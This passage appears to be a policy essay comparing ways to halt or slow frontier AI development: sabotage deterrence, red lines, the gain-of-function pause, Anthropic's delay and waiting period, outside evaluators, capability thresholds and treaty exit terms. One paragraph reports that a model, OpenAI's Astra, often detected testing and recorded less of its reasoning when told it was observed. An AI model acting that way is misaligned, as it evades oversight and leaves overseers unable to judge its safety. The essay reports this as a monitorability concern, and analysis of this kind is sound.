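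Under MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, the attack comes before the rival has finished. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal reason why it would have to. Suppose launching a nuclear first strike means a loss of *I* for the attacker. The strike has a chance *π* of destroying the enemy's weapons, and if it fails, retaliation adds a loss of *D*. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. If *I* is 1, *D* is 100 and *π* is 10 percent, the prize has to be worth more than 910. Each side can therefore deter a strike by making sure that enough of its weapons would survive. In an AI race, the winner could leave the loser unable to retaliate, so the threat of punishment afterwards would not restrain it.

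### Finding the project and drawing the line

A government can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress because a new algorithm can matter as much. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for that reason. He also points out that work may be spread over many laboratories, that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and that the same spies could steal secrets to speed up their own country's programme.

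It would be dangerous either to miss secret research or to see it where there is none. American analysts might, for example, mistake a stockpile of chips for a race to superintelligence when China was only preparing a national cloud service. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is cheating, and that warning signs appear 80 percent of the time if it is and 10 percent if it isn't. When the signs appear, the chance that the rival is cheating rises to only about 30 percent. On that evidence, a government might reasonably resume its own research or demand an inspection, but it would be reckless to attack.

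The threat also needs a red line, a clearly stated limit that would trigger a response. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt, tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence and finds that the red lines are its main weakness. Hendrycks suggested drawing one at the point where thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. MIRI objects that this is about the latest point at which anyone could react. Companies also approach it by automating a little more each month, so no single step would seem to justify an attack.

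The plan to get inspections by threatening sabotage is also circular. A government has to see inside a rival's laboratories to know whether the rival has crossed the line, but until it knows that, it can't use the crossing to force the laboratories open. MIRI thinks the government would have to threaten something else the rival values, which comes close to blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also think a red line can deter without being exact. The United States has never said precisely how large a cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has shut down its power grid to test the limit. They accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race for that risk, since frightened governments would consider sabotage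 even without a written doctrine.

That reply is fair as a prediction, but it doesn't answer the practical objection to relying on sabotage during a halt. Once two countries have switched off their known training sites, a country that cheated would use a hidden site, possibly a small one. Its rival could attack only the sites it knew about, which would be complying with the agreement.

### Would sabotage work?

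MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project without ending it. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can return to the last good one after an attack. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the two war games that MIRI's essay draws on, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise expect deterrence to slow progress but not stop it permanently.

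Delaying secret research might be enough during a halt. If sabotage set a breakout back by six months, the other country would have six more months to resume its own work or to negotiate. Sabotage would be much less useful as a permanent barrier to superintelligence, and Hendrycks and Khoja say they only want it to gain some years until governments can agree on something more stable.

A country could protect its project by moving it underground or dividing it among many sites. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, suggest that the United States might do this and threaten massive retaliation for any attack, though they call the strategy risky. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became resistant to cyberattack, missiles would be the only threat left. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protection would be slow and expensive, and that a government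 building such defenses while refusing to talk would reveal its intentions.

MAIM conflicts with the need to secure laboratories against theft before a halt, because it requires them to stay vulnerable. A rival might mistake ordinary protection against thieves for preparation for a breakout. MAIM also makes inspections harder to accept, since few governments would show their data centres to a country that had announced it might destroy them.

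### The danger of escalation

The country that threatens sabotage may be afraid to carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide that letting the United States get ahead was less dangerous than risking a nuclear war, and the threat of sabotage would then fail. A leader might decline to resume a very dangerous race for the same reason, because racing seemed more dangerous than falling behind.

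Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned that MAIM could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each country watched the other for signs of a breakthrough and misread what it saw. He expects AI to advance in many uneven steps, with no single moment that would justify a war. He proposes that, instead of making threats, the two governments improve their intelligence, make their infrastructure harder to damage and promise not to attack each other's AI programmes.

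*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, takes a similar approach. It aims to make the United States resilient enough that an attack would not be worthwhile, rather than to win the race or slow it.

If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, a breakout would bring a smaller advantage and both countries could halt with less fear. But Hendrycks and Khoja are concerned with automated research that accelerates suddenly, and resilience may not help against a rival that gains years of progress in a few months. Nobody can yet rule out either possibility, and a government that planned only for gradual progress would have few options if research accelerated suddenly.

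### What a country has to keep doing

A country can maintain the threat to resume dangerous capability research without continuing that research, if it has chips, electricity, engineers, a secure copy of the best model and someone with the authority to order a restart. In Gan's example, each month that a restart takes shortens the agreement by about four months. After the 1963 test ban, the United States aimed to be ready to restart testing within two or three months, which would be slow by this standard.

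Safety research also has to continue, partly because it makes the halt worth more to both countries and makes the threat to resume more believable, since the race would be less deadly. A country that halted safety work too would therefore weaken its own deterrent.

A military that relied on offensive cyber operations to stop a breakout would want to keep improving them, which would require more of the research that a halt would forbid. It could exempt that work, but its rival would then have to trust that the exemption covered nothing else. Covert sabotage with existing tools, or physical attack, would need no new AI, though those tools would become less effective as defences improved.

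Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing in AI so that it doesn't fall decisively behind. That is a good reason to reject a long unilateral halt, but a weaker reason to reject a mutual one, because the United States would then fall behind only if its rival cheated and the United States failed to respond in time.

The two threats can also work together. In Gan's example, a country caught cheating gets a payoff of 1.0, the same as in any other race. If sabotage reduced this to zero, the chance of discovery needed to deter a breakout would fall from 32 to 22 percent, a window of about 4.4 months would be enough, and the agreement would hold until about month 30. But this assumes that sabotage has no downside for the country using it and never leads to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence most important when there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive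 advantage is close, and sabotage is better suited to those situations than to routine enforcement.

Controlling the growth in chips would help both countries without any such risk. Each needs enough computing power to resume research, but every data centre that one country builds weakens the other's threat to resume, because it leaves the other less time to respond. In Gan's model, this window would stop shrinking if neither country added computing power that it could use for research. Renewing a one-year halt every year would not stop the window from shrinking, because the chips bought in the first year would still be there in the second.

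## What can be agreed between full speed and a full stop?

Governments that want more than a dialogue but won't all accept a full halt have to agree on four terms. The scope is which research stops. The trigger is the event that makes a limit apply, such as a date, a test score or a training run above a certain size. The duration is how long the limit lasts, and the exit is the procedure for loosening or ending it. Companies might accept a halt on large training runs that lapses after 60 days, but the same halt with no agreed exit could ruin them.

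### Drawing a line around the research

Most proposals would stop work that makes the most advanced models more capable, but allow safety research, defence, testing and work on verification tools. Each exemption can also allow some of the work the proposals are meant to stop. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a safety method in which people compare samples of an AI system's behaviour and the system learns from their choices. An exemption for safety work would have covered this method, which a few years later helped turn language models into ChatGPT.

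Other research doesn't make any model more dangerous but could still make an agreement fail. For example, methods for training one model across many small sites make secret training harder to detect. The November 2025 draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would therefore also restrict research that could make compliance harder to verify.

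The United States had a similar problem with gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in January 2012, but it lasted a year. In the summer of 2014, government laboratories disclosed several accidents, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. That October the White House halted new federal funding for some gain-of-function research.

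The pause covered experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more contagious through the air, in mammals. The government also asked scientists already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. Scientists could still test natural viruses unless the tests were likely to make the viruses more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

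According to Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the pause stopped 21 projects, and his agency later exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. Ordinary mice don't catch MERS, so scientists had been adapting the virus to infect them so they could test vaccines and drugs. These experiments met the pause's definition because they made the virus more harmful to a mammal, though few people had been thinking of such work.

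Virologists complained that the pause was too broad and had interrupted useful work. Critics of the research, such as the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thought the most dangerous flu experiments had done little to prepare the world for a pandemic and could start one by accident. The pause applied only to federal money, so private and foreign laboratories could continue without that money.

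In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review. A panel at the Department of Health and Human Services would weigh the risks and benefits of projects likely to create an especially dangerous and contagious pathogen of any kind. The policy exempted vaccine development and the monitoring of natural viruses. In 2019 Lipsitch and a colleague objected that the panel had approved flu experiments without publishing its reasons or its members' names. In May 2025 Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote stricter rules.

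One grant shows how much oversight depended on researchers reporting their own results. In 2016 NIH decided that the pause did not cover bat coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which the American organisation EcoHealth Alliance was funding. But it required the researchers to stop and report to it if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that one altered virus had made mice sicker, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said that the viruses in the grant were too distantly related to the one that caused COVID-19 to have become it.

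An AI halt would probably need a similar definition, based on what a project can be expected to produce rather than its subject. But developers are poor at predicting what a new model will be able to do, so a company could sincerely expect a harmless result and get a dangerous one. Someone other than the company or agency that wants the work would have to decide on exemptions and publish the reasons. Governments would also need a way to enforce the halt other than withholding public money, because private investors pay for most of the research.

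### Waiting periods and checkpoints

A limit can apply on a fixed schedule or when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. 80,000 Hours (2026) compares the second kind, a checkpoint, to a rule that builders must prove a skyscraper is safe before they add more floors. A checkpoint delays development only until the problem is solved. But the tests may be wrong, and the dangerous model already exists when a company reaches the checkpoint, so somebody could steal it. A fixed schedule is easier to check, but it applies regardless of how dangerous a particular model is.

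In his November essay, Amodei proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and limits on the pace of the frontier. He also described what Anthropic had already done.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Smaller research projects continue. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the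 company has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing, "A six-week delay is very substantial." Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and limited its own staff's use of one model while testing continued.

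The most original measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may not use it to make future models more capable, though they may use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants a law that makes every leading company wait 60 to 90 days and lets a public agency extend the period. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

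A wait before researchers can use a new model matters more as AI does more of the research. Suppose the next model takes 120 days of work with the old model's help, and the new model would make that work *k* times as fast. If researchers keep using the old model during a wait of *w* days, the wait delays the next model by *w*(1 − 1/*k*) days.

| How much the new model speeds up research | Next model with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
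|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 96 days | 99 days | 108 days | 114 days |
| 2 times | 60 days | 67 days | 90 days | 105 days |
| 10 times | 12 days | 25 days | 66 days | 93 days |

If the new AI model speeds up research only a little, even a 90-day wait adds less than three weeks to the cycle. If it makes research ten times as fast, a 60-day wait turns a 12-day cycle into one of more than two months. The proposed law would therefore delay companies little now and would mainly prevent a sudden acceleration. Anthropic's own 14-day period is too short to prevent one. The example assumes that nobody cheats and that rivals abroad wait too. In Gan's model, a similar rule could increase the danger if only the leading country followed it.

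### Who checks the company?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. That disclosure makes it more likely that the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but it also means the decision was several weeks old when Amodei announced it. The post's criticism of the 14-day wait is that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, and that Amodei doesn't say whether anyone will check which jobs used the new model.

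The embedded evaluators could check this. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun to give a METR team access much like an employee's. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

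METR's report of 5 November showed what this access can achieve. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that about 80 percent of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. But Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, welcomes the evaluators but says the companies have not fully kept their promise of employee-like access. He also doubts that mandatory tests and risk reports will constrain companies, because a company could write a report that satisfied the law but revealed little.

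If two governments relied on evaluators during an interim halt, the company under review could not make the final decision on redactions. Amodei's proposed law would help with enforcement because, according to Mynavi News, it would let the authorities block a model's training or internal use as well as its release.

### Altman and Brockman's limits

Hours after Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how intelligent AI systems become relative to people, because people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if it behaved well. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before it passed each capability threshold.

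They would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is 1/*p*, where *p* is the average probability (using the geometric mean) that the model gives the correct next word. A model that averages 25 percent has a perplexity of 4, and one that averages 50 percent has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. Companies can track perplexity during training, before anyone has tested the model for dangerous skills.

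Perplexity would be hard to turn into a treaty limit. Results depend on which text the testers use, how the model divides it into pieces and whether the model has seen it before. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A model might also become much better at hacking with hardly any change in its perplexity, so Altman and Brockman would use other tests as well.

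They would make the first threshold depend on monitorability, which means how well people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI's Astra might have failed a strict test of this. According to 80,000 Hours, safety testers found before its release that the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe.

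Altman and Brockman give no figure for the first threshold and name nobody to enforce it. They rely on shared standards among companies, whereas Amodei wants a law. Their best argument for a common rule comes from OpenAI's experience. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether its competitors followed comparable standards. Competition can also undo a company's restraint. In 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

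### Do the rules serve the leading firms?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, accuses Amodei of proposing rules that would let established companies keep out new competitors, Freedom Bunker reports. He adds that Amodei discusses at length how to make AI trustworthy, but not regulators. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, can easily pay for government tests, evaluators and a 90-day wait. A smaller company trying to reach the frontier would have the same costs and far less money.

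The charge is stronger against some rules than others. Testing and evaluation cost about the same whoever builds the model, so they burden a challenger more. A waiting period probably burdens the leader most, because it applies to models that greatly extend what AI can do, and a company that is catching up trains fewer of those. The rules would also cover only companies at or near the frontier. A levy proportional to computing power could pay for the tests and remove much of rich firms' advantage.

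Anthropic's lobbying gives critics a better reason for suspicion. In October Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent danger of it causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or badly injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Two days after the full text appeared, an Anthropic official said the company would revise that part, and Amodei now says states should be free to go further in most areas.

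Chinese critics make a similar complaint about countries. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, which in September accused Amodei of trying to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". If American companies wrote the tests, they could choose thresholds they had already passed. For Beijing to accept the thresholds, a joint American and Chinese body would have to set them.

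### How a halt ends

Earlier treaties don't give negotiators a model for ending an agreement once it has done its job. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for when to do this. Their exit terms mostly cover countries that want to leave early. The ABM Treaty, for example, let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests.

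Finke assumes an agreement among China and the NATO countries that caps the computing power used to train a model, and asks under what conditions the cap should rise. He rates each possible condition by how accurately it reflects the real danger, how easily everyone can tell when it has been met, how much freedom it leaves governments, and whether it has worked before.

| Condition for loosening the limits | Accuracy | Ease of verification | National freedom | Precedent |
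|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

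Ending a halt on a fixed date is simple, but companies that expect it to end can spend the time preparing to race again. The halt could instead end after a period without incidents, but a clean record among models below the size limit is weak evidence that larger ones are safe. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

Progress on safety is the most relevant condition but the hardest to define. Finke considers asking a council of experts whether the risk has fallen enough, but governments may disagree with its judgment. A precise test is easier to agree on, but it may miss the danger. In one study he describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

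He proposes stopping first, under a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would propose conditions for loosening the limits. If the governments couldn't accept the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In the gain-of-function pause, officials similarly halted the funding first and then took three years to write the policy that replaced the pause.

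Any country could also leave the agreement in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, and he wants members to have time to stay ahead of an outsider that starts building one. He would omit this right if no country outside the agreement could catch up.

Five years is probably too long for an interim halt that no parliament has ratified. A better model is the 2013 Iran deal, which the parties first agreed for six months and then extended while they negotiated. It also matters a great deal whether the halt ends or continues by default. If it lapses unless everyone renews it, a government that wants to resume research needs only to stall. A halt that continues until someone gives notice would force that government to leave openly and explain why. Most of the negotiating states would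 prefer the halt to continue by default, but the one that feels it is falling behind would want it to lapse.

### Two designs for a full agreement

The November 2025 draft agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (total calculations). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. If each chip carries out about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice, 16 of them could complete the largest unmonitored run in 18 days but would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

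These limits are very strict. By the same arithmetic, 100,000 H100 chips running for five months perform about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, 500 times what the draft would allow. The draft would even ban training a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations and which anyone can already download. The draft's stated reason for the low ceiling is that nobody knows what size of run is dangerous, and that setting the ceiling too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

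People could go on using existing models, and researchers could train small ones. But until the agreement took effect, it would not stop companies from training larger models or finding better methods. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then after 30 months of talks a training run at the agreement's computing limit would produce a model that would have needed about 13 times as much computing when the talks began. To account for this, the draft lets the parties change the thresholds, and it includes a plan to phase in the limits. The halt could last for decades. According to Finke, the conditions for ending it include an expert consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

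The AI Futures Project's Plan A puts the halt much later, with an agreement in 2029, a pause in 2035 and a restart in 2040. If governments can sustain a pause for only a limited time, it makes sense to wait until researchers have the most capable models they can still control, because they will learn more from those than from today's. The six years between the agreement and the pause would also give engineers time to finish monitoring tools, some of which Scher and Thiergart expected to take up to five years.

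The pause could come too late. At Ho's rate, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall about 500-fold between 2029 and 2035, so a run that takes 100,000 chips in 2029 would take about 200 in 2035. Inspectors would have little chance of finding so few chips unless governments had tracked every new one since the agreement began. The pause would also last five years, about three times as long as the 19 months that cooperation lasts in Gan's main example.

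People who think a disaster could come from the next generation of models will therefore prefer the draft's early ceiling. Plan A makes more sense to someone who expects several more years of manageable progress. Neither would restrain research during the interim period, which under Plan A would last until at least 2029. Lifland's proposal for an American pause as soon as possible would cover part of that time, as would a waiting period like Amodei's if both countries adopted it. The hardwired pause would start too slowly to help much.

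### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | What stops or slows | What goes on | Trigger | Duration and exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain-of-function pause, 2014 | New federal money for risky work on three kinds of virus | Tests on natural viruses, exempted projects, work without federal money | Expected result of the experiment | Three years, until a review replaced it |
| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller research, safety work | The company's decision | At least six weeks, until the company is satisfied |
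| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to build successors | Safety and security work, research with older models | End of training | 14 days |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | The same, at every leading company | Research with older models | A large gain in capability | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Progress past each capability threshold | Work below the threshold | Perplexity and other tests | Until the company shows sufficient safeguards |
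| Finke's agreement | Training above a computing ceiling | Smaller training runs | Size of the run | Five years, with a possible two more; exit at four months' notice |
| Draft agreement, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some research on algorithms | Existing models, small runs | Size of the run and type of research | Possibly decades, until experts agree that it is safe |
| Plan A | AI development, from 2035 | Development between the agreement and the pause | An agreed pause six years after the 2029 agreement | Restart in 2040 |
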